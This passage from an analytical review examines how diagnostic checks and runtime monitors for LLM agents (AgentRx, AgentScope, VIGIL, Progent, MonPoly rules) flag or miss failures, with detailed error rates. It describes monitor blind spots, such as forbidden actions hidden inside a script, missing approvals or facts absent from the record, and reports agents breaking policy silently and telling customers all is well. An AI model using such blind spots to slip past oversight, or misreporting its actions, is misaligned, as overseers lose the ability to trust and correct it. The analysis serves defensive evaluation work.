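In their summary, Barke and colleagues give a much larger number for AgentRx, a 75% average improvement in step localization over prior work. The prior work is the judge that Zhang and colleagues built for Who&When. Barke and colleagues converted their own trajectories to its format and changed its prompt to ask for the first unrecoverable failure. The modified judge found the critical step in 18.8% of τ-bench judgments, compared with 42.7% for AgentRx. On Flash, the judge scored 64.3% and AgentRx 82.5%. On RelWork, the judge scored 32.6% and AgentRx 61.5%.

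The 75% is a relative gain. In these three domains, AgentRx scores 24, 18 and 29 percentage points higher than the older judge, which are relative gains of 127%, 28% and 89%. The relative gain is largest on τ-bench mainly because the older judge scored so low there.

Much of the improvement also comes from sources other than the log. Barke and colleagues' own baseline, which has no flags to read, already scores 29.9% on τ-bench, 80.2% on Flash and 51.9% on RelWork. Two thirds of the 29-point gap on RelWork therefore comes from replacing one judge prompt with another. The log contributes nothing to the 82.5% reported for AgentRx on Flash, because that figure is for its best configuration, a judge that received the taxonomy checklist without the log. Adding the log to Barke and colleagues' baseline produces an average relative gain of 17% over the four domains.

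The AgentRx paper also reports a 30% improvement in naming the failure category over its own baseline. That figure matches the average relative gain from picking the best configuration in each domain. When the log is the only addition, the average gain is 20%. Someone setting up AgentRx for a new agent has no labelled runs with which to choose the best configuration, so the smaller figures are a better guide to how much the log will help.

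### Which failures the log helps to name

Barke and colleagues break down category accuracy on τ-bench by type of failure. Both judges in this comparison had the checklist, but only one had the log. The largest reliable change was for runs in which the agent misunderstood the goal or its limits and planned wrongly. The judge named this category correctly in 1 of 18 judgments (5.6%) without the log and 11 of 18 (61.1%) with it, based on six runs judged three times each. For misread tool output, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 100% across eight runs. Accuracy for system failures rose from 0 to 66.7%, but that category has only one run, judged three times.

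With the log, accuracy fell slightly, from 75% to 66.7%, for failures to follow an instruction or plan. Barke and colleagues explain that the judge without the log used this category as a catch-all. It would therefore be right whenever the label happened to apply, so part of its 75% did not reflect skill in diagnosis.

These gains may not come from the evidence alone. Each flag also lists candidate categories, and a judge could copy one without following the evidence. Judging the runs again with the candidate categories removed from the log would separate the two effects.

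In three categories, the judge was never right, with or without the log. Two are rare, with one run of invented information and two of requests that no tool could serve. The third, under-specified user intent, is the most common category on τ-bench and the critical failure in 13 of the 39 runs. In such a run, like the one with the black lamp, the agent can fail without breaking any rule. A log of the agent's violations is then little help to a judge, and it may direct attention to the agent when the fault is in the task. Even if the log had led to the right category in the other 26 runs, accuracy on τ-bench would have been only 67%.

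### Other models

Barke and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. OpenAI's o3 replaced GPT-5 as the judge. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, both wrote the constraints and judged the runs. They report only category accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each cell again gives the percentage without the log, then with it.

| Domain | o3, step | o3, category | DeepSeek-V3.2, category |
|---|---|---|---|
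| τ-bench | 29.1 → 27.4 | 32.5 → 35.0 | 21.4 → 28.2 |
| Flash | 61.9 → 65.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 35.7 → 41.3 |
| Magentic-One | 34.1 → 33.3 | 43.2 → 43.9 | 36.0 → 34.7 |
| RelWork | 52.6 → 54.8 | 52.6 → 44.4 | 30.4 → 29.6 |

With o3 as the judge, the large τ-bench gain in step accuracy disappears. The log helped o3 there only when combined with the checklist, with step accuracy reaching 34.2%. On RelWork, o3 found the step slightly more often with the log but named the category correctly in 60 judgments instead of 71. This is the largest loss in the table, in a domain where GPT-5 gained almost nine points from the log. The log's value thus depends on the judge as well as on the flags.

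DeepSeek-V3.2 produced usable constraints in every domain. It raised 356 flags on τ-bench, about nine per run. The log improved its category accuracy by 6.8 points on τ-bench and 5.6 on Flash, but lowered it slightly on the other two. The τ-bench baseline had a standard deviation of 6.7 points between rounds, so that gain is less certain than GPT-5's. Barke and colleagues conclude that AgentRx does not depend on GPT-5. This is true of the software, which ran from start to finish with DeepSeek-V3.2, but the benefit on RelWork did not carry over.

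A better judge can improve diagnosis more than a log does. On Flash, GPT-5 scored 18 points higher than o3 when neither had the log, while adding the log raised o3's score by four points. In the other three domains, the two models scored about the same without the log. All three judges date from 2025, and newer models may find more of these failures without a log or make better use of the flags.

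Barke and colleagues also ran AgentRx, without changing its code, on 1,022 trajectories from MAST, an earlier collection of multi-agent failures. It returned a step, a category and supporting violations for every trajectory. This run shows that AgentRx can process logs from many systems, but it does not measure how often the diagnoses are right, because MAST has no labels for the critical step.

### Step-by-step generation and its cost

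The figures so far come from step-by-step constraint generation, which usually outperformed one-shot generation, though less consistently than Barke and colleagues state. They compared the two methods in four domains with three judge set-ups each: the log alone, the log with separate calls for step and category, and the log with the checklist. In step accuracy, step-by-step generation did better in seven of the twelve comparisons and one-shot generation in three, with two ties. One-shot generation led by 42.7% to 39.3% on τ-bench with the checklist, and by less than a percentage point in two of the Magentic-One comparisons. The claim nearly holds for category accuracy, where step-by-step generation did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

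On Magentic-One, the mean distance was 22.5 steps for the baseline judge without a log, 14.1 for one-shot generation with the checklist, and 12.4 for step-by-step generation with the same checklist. The paper cites the drop from 22.5 to 12.4 as evidence that one-shot generation does worse on long runs, but the difference between the two generation methods is 1.7 steps.

Step-by-step and one-shot generation differ most in exact step accuracy on RelWork, where runs average 5,837 tokens, about a third of the Magentic-One average. Run length therefore can't fully explain the difference. With the log alone, accuracy on RelWork was 61.5% for step-by-step generation and 47.4% for one-shot generation. The judge reached 51.9% with no log, so a log from a poorly chosen method can be worse than none.

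At the GPT-5 prices that Barke and colleagues assumed, the baseline judge costs 5 cents per trajectory. AgentRx costs 18 cents when it generates the constraints in one shot, and about 81% of that pays for writing them. The step-by-step method that produced the 12.8-point gain on τ-bench must cost more because it calls the model for each prefix, but Barke and colleagues don't report its cost.

Assuming that the cost is similar in each domain, each additional correct diagnosis cost about $1.20 on τ-bench and nearly $6 on Magentic-One. One-shot generation with the log alone reached 41.0% on τ-bench, so an additional 13 cents per run yielded 11 more correct steps per hundred runs. Both prices are low compared with the cost of the twenty minutes or more that an annotator needs for a run. On RelWork, accuracy fell despite the extra spending. Developers also don't know which diagnoses the log has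 corrected, so they save less time than these prices suggest.

### A cheaper competitor

The comparisons above all come from the team that built AgentRx. A separate team at Huawei, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), compared AgentRx with their own system, LiteTrajEval, in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*. They ran both systems with GPT-5-mini on 73 runs from the first AgentRx benchmark, 44 from Magentic-One and 29 from τ-bench, and chose a low-cost configuration for AgentRx.

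LiteTrajEval also gives its judge automatic signals, but much simpler ones. A language model reads samples of tool output from earlier runs and writes text patterns that indicate a warning or an error. Software then applies these patterns to each new run, marks suspicious steps, and shortens the record to at most 50,000 characters, cutting unmarked steps first. The judge produces the diagnosis in a single call. Because the patterns are reusable, the system avoids writing new constraints, which accounts for most of AgentRx's expense.

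Phan and colleagues grouped the annotated failures of each run and counted a group as matched if a system reported a failure within one step of it. On τ-bench, LiteTrajEval matched 22 of 28 groups and AgentRx 14 of 27. The totals differ because they leave out runs in which a system reported no failure. On Magentic-One, LiteTrajEval matched 66% and AgentRx 40%. Judging all 73 runs cost $0.42 with LiteTrajEval and $2.46 with AgentRx.

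The Magentic-One comparison probably favours LiteTrajEval. Both systems reported a failure in 43 runs, which contain 77 groups. AgentRx's judge names one step per run, so it could match at most about 43 groups, or 56%. LiteTrajEval can list several candidate steps, and the measure doesn't penalise wrong ones. On τ-bench, most runs have only one group, so naming a single step is hardly a limitation, but a system that lists several steps still has more chances to match the group. A fair test would ask each system for one step and score it against the critical failure.

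Even so, the result weakens the case for custom constraints in routine use, because simple patterns and one well-designed call may do as well. The patterns can't replace the judge, however. Phan and colleagues found that patterns alone reported a failure in only 9 of the 29 τ-bench runs. They can't detect mistakes that produce no error message, such as a miscounted T-shirt.

### Fixed invariants in AgentScope

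AgentScope takes the opposite approach to LiteTrajEval and uses many specialised checks. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), who built it, call these checks neural invariants in *DIAGNOSING WITH INSIGHTS*. Each is a condition that a sound run should satisfy, and a language model evaluates whether the run does. Neural invariants resemble AgentRx's semantic checks, except that AgentScope's developers wrote them in advance, one for each of ten failure modes, such as repeating steps without progress, stopping too early or calling a tool incorrectly.

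The system works in three stages:

1. It converts the trajectory into a graph. Each node is a step, with its role, its content and a structured summary of its purpose, reasoning, action and signals such as expressed confidence. Edges show which steps depend on which.
2. It tests the graph for each failure mode, sending the language model only the steps and context relevant to that test. It keeps every violation as a candidate, with evidence.
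3. A judge reads the candidates together with the full trajectory and chooses the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome.

The invariant for a mismatch between reasoning and action shows the form. It is violated if there is an action step t for which

aligned(purpose at t − 1, action at t, tool at t, arguments at t) = false

The function "aligned" calls a language model to check whether the action and the tool fit the purpose the agent just stated, and whether the action advances the task. If an agent says it will look up an order and then cancels the order, the function should return false.

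Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on the 184 runs of Who&When and on AgentErrata, their own dataset of 303 runs. They made AgentErrata by taking successful runs of web and programming tasks, introducing a fault from one of the ten failure modes, and checking by hand that the result was a valid failed run. They compared AgentScope with two judges from Zhang and colleagues, which use no invariants. One reads the whole trajectory at once, and the other goes through it step by step and sees only the steps up to that point. The table gives exact step accuracy in per cent, with GPT-5.1 as the model and no reference solution.

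| Dataset | Runs | AgentScope | Step-by-step judge | All-at-once judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata | 303 | 31.35 | 1.32 | 3.30 |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 126 | 25.40 | 25.40 | 21.43 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | 58 | 22.41 | 24.14 | 3.45 |

On AgentErrata, AgentScope found the faulty step in 95 runs, compared with 10 for the all-at-once judge and 4 for the step-by-step judge. On Who&When, it had no advantage over the step-by-step judge. When answers within three steps of the labeled step were counted as correct, AgentScope did worse than that judge on both parts of the dataset, scoring 29% against 45% on the hand-crafted systems.

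Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels. Who&When usually marks the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome, and many of its GPT-5.1 answers are later steps in the same chain of errors. Their explanation is plausible, but the design of AgentErrata also favours AgentScope. The injected faults come from the same ten modes that the invariants test for, and the developers tuned the invariants on synthetic examples of those modes. Natural failures may not fit any of them. An injected fault is also easier to isolate because the original run succeeded, so it probably contains fewer other errors that could raise flags.

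The results with other models are more favourable to AgentScope. With GPT-4o on the algorithm-generated systems, AgentScope scored 28.57% and the better of the two judges scored 16.67%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hand-crafted systems, the scores were 25.86% and 15.51%. As with AgentRx, the benefit varies with the model.

AgentScope's gain of 28 points or more is not directly comparable with AgentRx's 12.8, so the difference doesn't show that fixed invariants work better. AgentRx's baseline judge already has category definitions and a procedure for finding the critical step. AgentScope adds the graph, the invariants and the final selection together, so its gain doesn't isolate the effect of the invariants. Its category scoring is also more lenient, because AgentScope may name several failure modes and is marked correct if any of them matches, while AgentRx has to choose one.

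Scores from different datasets also depend on where the labelled steps tend to fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested the simple rule of always naming the last step. On one set of retail runs, where many failures were omissions by the agent, the rule was right 96% of the time and beat every trained localizer in the study. The paper therefore measures a method's skill by subtracting the score of the best positional rule (always naming the first, middle or last step) from the method's score. Comparing the same judge with and without a log on the same runs is less exposed to this problem, because both conditions use the same labels.

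AgentScope and AgentRx come closest to a common test on Magentic-One runs, which appear in both Who&When's hand-crafted systems subset and Barke and colleagues' benchmark. The two benchmarks' labels differ, but neither system helped a GPT-5-class judge much on these runs. AgentScope found the labelled step in 13 of 58 runs, compared with 14 for the unguided step-by-step judge. With AgentRx's log, the judge gave two more correct answers out of 132.

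## Why do checks flag correct steps and miss faulty ones?

To flag a step correctly, a check needs a sound constraint, written by a language model, and a record that contains the facts the constraint depends on. Software must then find the steps the constraint applies to and read the right values from the record. A mistake or gap at any of these points can put a correct step in the violation log or keep a faulty one out.

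Barke and colleagues give no false positive rate for AgentRx's checks. The best measurements come from related systems that test an agent's actions as it works and can block them. These systems apply similar constraints to similar records, and in 2026 several groups counted how often these systems' checks were wrong.

### Rules that lose a condition

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that vendors publish for agents to load. Claude Opus 4.6 translates a skill's documentation into formal rules. A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements are consistent with each other, then determines whether the agent's run breaks any of the rules. The solver applies each rule exactly as written, so a mistranslated rule produces the same wrong verdict every time the case comes up.

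One skill's documentation had a rule about bulk calendar changes. The translated rule left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved only one event. In AgentRx's terms, the missing word was part of the guard. The telecom rule that lost its condition in Sharma and colleagues' sample had the same defect.

A condition lost from the assertion does the opposite. The check then demands too little, so it passes steps that it should flag. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this effect on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. Each operation had a list of conditions that must hold at the moment it takes effect. They removed one condition at a time and replayed 3,456 actions that three language models had proposed:

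- Without the condition that policy still permits the action, the check let unsafe actions through in 8.0% of decisions.
- Without the operational condition, for example that the job really has failed, the figure was 6.4%.
- Without the condition that nobody has already carried out the action, it was 4.0%.
- Without the condition that the data are intact, it was zero, because the condition against repeating an action happened to block the same cases.

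Such an omission can go unnoticed when another condition stops the same operations. When Zheng and colleagues removed both of the overlapping conditions, the check passed partly completed operations that either condition alone would have stopped.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs. It flagged 69 of the 72 runs that contained a violation and 8 of the 80 that did not, a false positive rate of 10%. They attribute the false positives to translation, which sometimes made a rule too broad or gave it the wrong order of events. The rate is probably higher in practice, because they discarded runs in which the documentation was ambiguous or the record lacked the evidence to decide, and a checker is likely to make more mistakes on such runs.

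VIGIL also raised 44 alerts on 216 executions of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. That is a precision of 77%, compared with 90% on the labelled runs, where violations were probably more common.

### Rules that allow too little

Progent, an earlier system, turns a policy into an allowlist of permitted tool calls and arguments and blocks everything else. Li and colleagues tested it on the same 152 runs. It blocked a call in 47 of the 80 runs that had no violation, and in every case the call was harmless but missing from the list. Documentation rarely names every safe command, file path or argument, so an allowlist drawn from it will have gaps.

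Progent caught 40 of the 72 violations, a recall of 55.6%. Its false positive rate was 58.8%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95. A block was slightly less likely in a run with a violation than in one without, so on these runs it was almost useless as evidence of whether the agent had broken a rule.

The test did not suit Progent, a competitor's system that Li and colleagues adapted for it. Progent judges one call at a time, but many violations in those runs depend on the order of events. They also tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. A single call often reveals the violation there, and Progent flagged 95% of the violating runs and 15% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 6. An allowlist makes sense for security, where wrongly blocking a call may do less harm than a breach. If used to diagnose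 a failed run, it would flag anything unusual the agent did, including sensible attempts to work around a problem.

Hand-written rules can be just as unreliable. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote five checks in ordinary code for the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Each check could reject a tool call before it changed the database. The researchers counted each rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that call.

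| Check | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reservation eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Does the action respect the basic economy rules? | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 | 100% |

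The five checks together had a precision of 80%, but 40 of the baggage check's 42 rejections were wrong. That check used no language model that could misjudge a message, and it consistently made the same error. The second check's figure of 78% is harder to interpret. If the agent changed a record without reading it first, it broke the rule, but the audit still counts the rejection as wrong if the reference solution made the same change.

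### Misread messages and tool names

A sound rule can produce a false flag if the software reads the wrong value. Suppose that in a run like the T-shirt one, the product tool lists 12 variants, 10 of them available, and the agent correctly replies, "Of our 12 T-shirt options, 10 are available." Because "are" separates the 10 from "available", the T-shirt check misses the 10 and falls back on the first number in the message, 12. It compares this with its own count of 10 available variants and reports a violation.

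The fallback can also hide a mistake. If the agent wrote, "Delivery takes 10 days, and we have 11 T-shirt options in stock", the function would extract 10, which matches the correct count, and pass the wrong answer of 11.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran into both kinds of error. They replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules about their order. Their five rules each require an approval before a risky kind of action:

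- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a setting or operating a device

To find these actions and the approvals, their software searched the names of the tools for fragments of words.

One fragment, "ack", was meant to match acknowledgements, but it also occurs in "slack", so the software mistook 595 tool calls for approvals. These were calls to tools for inviting or removing users of Slack, a messaging service, and each one switched off all five rules for the rest of its run. Correcting this error raised the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Another fragment, "transaction", was meant to match payments but also matched tools that only list past transactions. Correcting that error reduced the share of harmless runs that were flagged from 32.5% to 29.3%.

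Kekatos and colleagues found these errors because they validated their results. A single mistake in a shared list of word fragments had affected hundreds of calls. AgentRx's guards also use text patterns and tool names, but a language model writes new guards for each run, so a mistake in them is less likely to repeat across runs and harder to find by testing.

### Changes that make no difference

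Some flags report a condition that is real but harmless. For example, someone else may change a piece of data after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. A constraint that requires agents to act on current information would flag the action as a violation, but whether the action was wrong depends on what changed.

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent is about to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, to official use. It has read that the snapshot passed validation and is at version 17. The version would then change to 18 if an auditor added a note, which would leave the snapshot fit for promotion, or if a new validation failed, which would make promotion a mistake.

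Zheng and colleagues compared three checks that run just before an action takes effect. The first blocks the action if anything in the system has changed since the agent read the data. The second blocks it if the version of the relevant item has changed, and the third rechecks whether the conditions for the action still hold. In 1,600 trials where the change made the action unsafe, all three checks blocked it every time. In another 1,600 trials where the change was harmless, the first check blocked every action, the second blocked 80%, and the third blocked none.

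Once something has changed, the first check therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and the second has a ratio of 1.25. The 80% depends on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues built into the test, and other systems would produce other rates. They showed this in a second experiment, in which 16 programs changed the data at random moments. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version check's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. The check stayed the same, so a false positive rate measured in a system with few harmless changes may be far too low for one with many.

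AgentPex flagged an airline agent for not fetching the reservations again after cancelling two of them. As with the version check, the agent did lack information, but it had missed no problem.

### Approvals that were never on record

The MonPoly replay is the clearest example of weak flags. At least one of the five rules fired on 1,354 of the 1,931 runs in which an attack on GPT-4o succeeded (70.1%) and on 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). The results varied widely across the four task groups.

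| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged (%) | Benign runs flagged (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4 | 79.2 | 1.2 |
| Travel | 16.5 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| Workspace | 62.9 | 21.7 | 2.9 |
| Slack | 63.9 | 15.4 | 4.1 |
| All | 70.1 | 29.3 | 2.4 |

Suppose one run in ten contains a successful attack. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 2.4 raises the probability that a run contains one from 10% to 21%. In banking, a flag raises it only to 12%. The banking figure is imprecise because it comes from just 24 benign runs, 19 of which were flagged. But even if the rules flagged only 60% of benign banking runs over a larger sample, the likelihood ratio would be no more than 1.6.

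The rules are weak because AgentDojo never records approvals. The user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve anything along the way. Kekatos and colleagues found no approval in any of 6,899 runs. The rule "no transfer without prior approval" therefore flags every transfer. Each flag is accurate, since the agent did move money with no approval on record, but in a banking task the user often asked for the transfer.

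Classifying tools more accurately does not solve this problem. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand and found that their software had classified 47 correctly. When they used the hand labels instead, the rules flagged more attacks (79.9%) but also more benign runs (43.9%), and the likelihood ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.8. The software had missed some risky tools, and including them made the rules flag more of the agents' ordinary work.

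A flag is stronger evidence when the record can show whether the rule's condition was met. When Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule to fire only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data, its likelihood ratio in banking rose from 1.8 to 2.9.

The approval rule itself could work well in τ-bench's online shop. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from the benchmark's retail and airline tasks. In 52.5% of the runs, the user had given explicit permission before the agent changed anything. None of the 26 tools is an approval tool, so a search of tool names would have missed all of these approvals. AgentRx's confirmation check reads the customer's messages, so it can find these approvals.

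### How small error rates fill a log

A check that is wrong only 1% of the time sounds reliable, but a diagnostic system runs many checks on every step. If each step is clean, the expected number of false flags is:

false flags per run = steps × active checks per step × false positive rate

A check is active when its guard is satisfied. With ten active checks per step and a false positive rate of 1% per check, a clean retail run of 36 steps would log an average of 36 × 10 × 0.01 = 3.6 false violations. If the errors were independent, only 0.99³⁶⁰, or 2.7%, of such runs would have an empty log.

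Annotators found 52 failures in the 39 retail runs of the later AgentRx benchmark, or 1.3 per run. Even if the checks caught every failure and raised one flag for each, a typical log would contain 1.3 correct flags and 3.6 false ones, a precision of 27%. The false positive rate would have to fall below 0.4% for half the flags to be correct.

In practice, the errors are not independent, because a constraint with a missing condition repeats its mistake whenever the case it overlooks recurs, as VIGIL's calendar rule would for every single-event edit. The average could still be 3.6, but some logs would contain a dozen copies of one false flag and others none. A judge may mistake the dozen for a pattern in the agent's behaviour, although they all come from one bad rule.

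In AgentRx's results, DeepSeek-V3.2's constraints raised 356 flags on the retail runs, almost seven for each of the 52 annotated failures. If each failure accounted for exactly one flag, the other 304 flags, or 85%, would correspond to no failure that the annotators recorded.

That 85% is not a false positive rate, which would divide the number of false flags by the number of times a check ran on a step that satisfied the constraint. Barke and colleagues do not report the second number. If ten checks had run on each of 36 steps in each of the 39 runs, for about 14,000 evaluations, 304 false flags would be a false positive rate of 2.2%.

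Some of the 304 flags may also be correct. Several constraints can flag the same failure, such as when a malformed tool call also departs from the plan. The annotators recorded points where the agent failed to make progress toward a correct outcome, so they may have left out minor rule violations that made no difference. The comparison therefore shows how much material a judge must sort through for each failure the annotators recorded, but not how often the checks were wrong.

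The same model's constraints raised only 64 flags on Flash, compared with 55 annotated failures. Flash runs are much shorter, so they have fewer steps that can be falsely flagged. Flash also has no written policy, so the model had fewer rules to turn into checks.

### Forbidden actions that raise no error

Checks often miss faulty steps because tools accept whatever an agent sends them. The airline's cancellation tool in τ²-bench checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid this. The agent receives a normal response and may tell the customer that everything is in order. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures of an agent running on GPT-4o mini were silent in this way, meaning that the database ended up in the wrong state but no tool had reported an error.

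A check derived from the tool's schema would pass a call that is valid but violates the policy, and LiteTrajEval's error patterns would not match it. Only a constraint drawn from the policy can detect the violation.

How many violations produce no error depends on the tools. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the cancellation tool rejects any order that is no longer pending, so trying to cancel one produces an error and changes nothing. Reddy and colleagues also added their own checks there but gained nothing from them. Because of a coding mistake, one of the checks blocked corrected second attempts that the tool would have accepted.

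Checking a policy constraint also requires the right facts. In one airline task, the customer gives a false account of the booking to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. A check that reads only the conversation has to rely on that account, but Reddy and colleagues' check reads the reservation in the database. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with their checks and in at most one of 16 without them. A later check of the trajectory alone can use the true booking details only if the agent looked them up during the run.

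### Facts missing from the record

Sometimes the trajectory lacks the information needed to detect a violation. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files in the folder, which have ordinary names. One of them, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a planning document with pay guidance that only the personnel department and managers may see. Nothing in the request, the file list or the tool's response shows that the file is restricted.

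Wu and Gong wrote 120 cases of this sort, half with a violation and half without, and ran five models on each. In some cases the violation takes several steps to build up. For example, an agent reads a document meant for a partner company, then an internal financial report, and then sends the partner a summary of both. The agent is allowed to read both documents, and only the final message breaks the rules. People reviewed the 600 runs and found a violation in 304.

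A simple check searched the visible text for signs such as amounts of money, salary terms and words like "incident". It flagged 122 of these 304 violating runs and 5 of the 296 others, so its flags were right 96% of the time, but it missed 60% of the violations. A second checker had access to the organisation's records of who may see which document and which contacts are still active. It blocked 267 of the 304 violating runs, also with five false positives.

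This gap shows how much the missing facts mattered, though Wu and Gong chose conditions that make it large. They kept the relevant labels out of everything the agent could see and gave the second checker a complete set of records, which few companies have. Their text search was also deliberately crude. A better text checker could pick up some hints, since adding general company rules to the models' instructions cut violations in the 300 risky runs from 286 to 122, even though the models still could not see which files or contacts the rules covered.

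Violations like these are also hard to count in a diagnostic benchmark. An annotator who reads the trajectory the checks run on will usually miss the same hidden fact, so the benchmark will record no failure at that step.

### Work inside scripts and rules nobody wrote

An agent can also carry out many actions with one command. In one of VIGIL's three misses, a skill required an integrity check after the agent wrote an archive and before it deleted the original file. The agent ran a script, secure_archive.py, which created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. The record contains only the command that started the script, so VIGIL detected neither the write nor the deletion, and the rule never applied.

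VIGIL treats the record as complete, so any event missing from it is assumed not to have happened. A check can therefore miss a violation when a forbidden action goes unrecorded, or flag a correct step when the record omits a safeguard, such as an approval given by telephone or a validation performed inside a script.

Li and colleagues also measured how VIGIL performs when a monitor records the commands but not the values inside them, such as file paths and options. Recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 10.0% to 16.2%. Many of VIGIL's rules depend on which file a command touches, and the command's name alone was often not enough to apply them correctly.

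Some checks miss faulty steps because nobody foresaw the danger. Zheng and colleagues tested their checks on five hazards that the written conditions didn't cover. In one, a new job begins to depend on a file just before the agent deletes it, and the system stores that dependency in a separate table. The precise check, which had never blocked a harmless change, missed all five hazards in every trial. The two cruder checks stopped three of the five because those hazards also changed the item's version. So a check that reacts only to listed conditions avoids false flags but misses any hazard the list omits.

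Kekatos and colleagues saw the same limit on STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks that combine tool calls which look harmless one by one. Their rules missed 136 of the attacks because the final action, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar, was not one of the five risky kinds. The rules did worse on R-Judge, a set of agent records in which the harm often lies in what the agent wrote, such as unsafe advice or private information. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

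A check can also miss a fault when it relies on a value the agent wrote. Zheng and colleagues tried a version check that compared the current version with the number the agent had written in its request. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check let through an action based on the old one. This led to unsafe changes in 14.7% of the model's decisions. There were no unsafe changes when the software used the version it had recorded itself. A diagnostic check should likewise take its reference value from a tool's output whenever it can, as the T-shirt check does.

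### What the absence of a flag can show

The likelihood ratio also works for a missing flag. It is the share of violating runs that the check misses, divided by the share of clean runs that it doesn't flag. The closer this ratio is to zero, the more strongly a missing flag suggests that the run is clean. The table applies this calculation to the checks above and shows the probability of a violation when a check raises no flag, assuming it was 50% beforehand. It also includes a comparison by Li and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.6 read each of the 152 runs and judged it without formal rules.

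| Check | Violating runs missed (%) | Clean runs left alone (%) | Likelihood ratio of no flag | Probability of a violation after no flag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 4.2 | 90.0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 reading the same runs | 33.3 | 93.8 | 0.36 | 26 |
| MonPoly rules on AgentDojo | 29.9 | 70.7 | 0.42 | 30 |
| Wu and Gong's text search | 59.9 | 98.3 | 0.61 | 38 |
| Progent on VIGIL's runs | 44.4 | 41.3 | 1.08 | 52 |

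A check whose flags are strong evidence of a violation may provide little evidence when it raises no flag. Flags from the text search are the strongest evidence in the table, with a likelihood ratio of about 24, but the absence of a flag only lowers the probability of a violation from 50% to 38%. A flag from Opus 4.6 was slightly stronger evidence than one from VIGIL, with a ratio of 10.7 against 9.6, but the absence of a flag was far more informative from VIGIL because it missed so few violations.

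VIGIL's 4% applies only to violations of documented rules that Li and colleagues could identify from the evidence they had. A run that passes VIGIL may still contain a mistake that no rule covers or that depends on a fact outside the record.

AgentRx's log does not support even this limited inference. It lists only violations, so a step without a flag may have passed a relevant check, or no relevant check may have applied to it. To treat a missing flag as evidence, a judge would need to know which constraint ran at the step, that the step satisfied it, and how often that constraint misses a real violation. For example, a record that the T-shirt recount had run and passed would be good evidence against a miscount at step 7, but it would not show whether the agent had authenticated the customer at step 3.

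Diagnosis starts after a run has failed, so something went wrong even if the log is empty. If the checks that ran are known to miss few violations, an empty log makes it less likely that the agent broke the rules they test and more likely that the failure had a cause they could not have caught, such as an under-specified request on τ-bench.

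## When does a real violation point to the wrong step?

A check can correctly report that an agent broke a rule and still send an engineer to the wrong step. Such off-cause flags come from three kinds of violation:

- A symptom follows from an earlier error. If an agent misreads an order number and then tries to cancel an order that doesn't exist, the rejected call is a symptom.
- A recovered error is a mistake that the agent puts right before it can spoil the result.
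- A harmless breach breaks a rule without affecting the outcome, such as a forbidden remark to a customer in a run that failed because of a miscount.

### Symptoms of an earlier error

In one Magentic-One run, the Orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it had not been, and planned its next steps around the file. At step 51, a safety policy blocked the run, and the Orchestrator gave a final answer that was not based on anything the agents had found. Barke and colleagues classify the critical failure as invention of new information, because of the imaginary download. AgentRx instead diagnosed the failure as a triggered guardrail.

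The block was real, but removing it would not have supplied the PDF. It was still reasonable to suspect the block, because guardrails were the critical failure in 9 of the 44 Magentic-One runs, while invented information was the critical failure in only 4. One question on the taxonomy checklist is whether the plan would have been feasible and correct without the block. Here it would not have been, but a judge had to find the false belief about the download to see that.

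Barke and colleagues call the block a downstream symptom but do not explain how the false belief led to it. The block may have been an unrelated event in a run that was already going to fail.

The chain of events is clearer in the shop run where the agent made an invalid call to the modification tool at step 17, without naming replacements. At step 21, the agent tried to get around the restriction by naming an item as its own replacement, which was also invalid. A check could correctly flag both calls, but the second was a response to the first, and the annotators marked step 17 as critical.

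The same visible error can also have different causes in different runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, therefore labels what triggered the decisive error instead of its final symptom.

### Errors the agent recovers from

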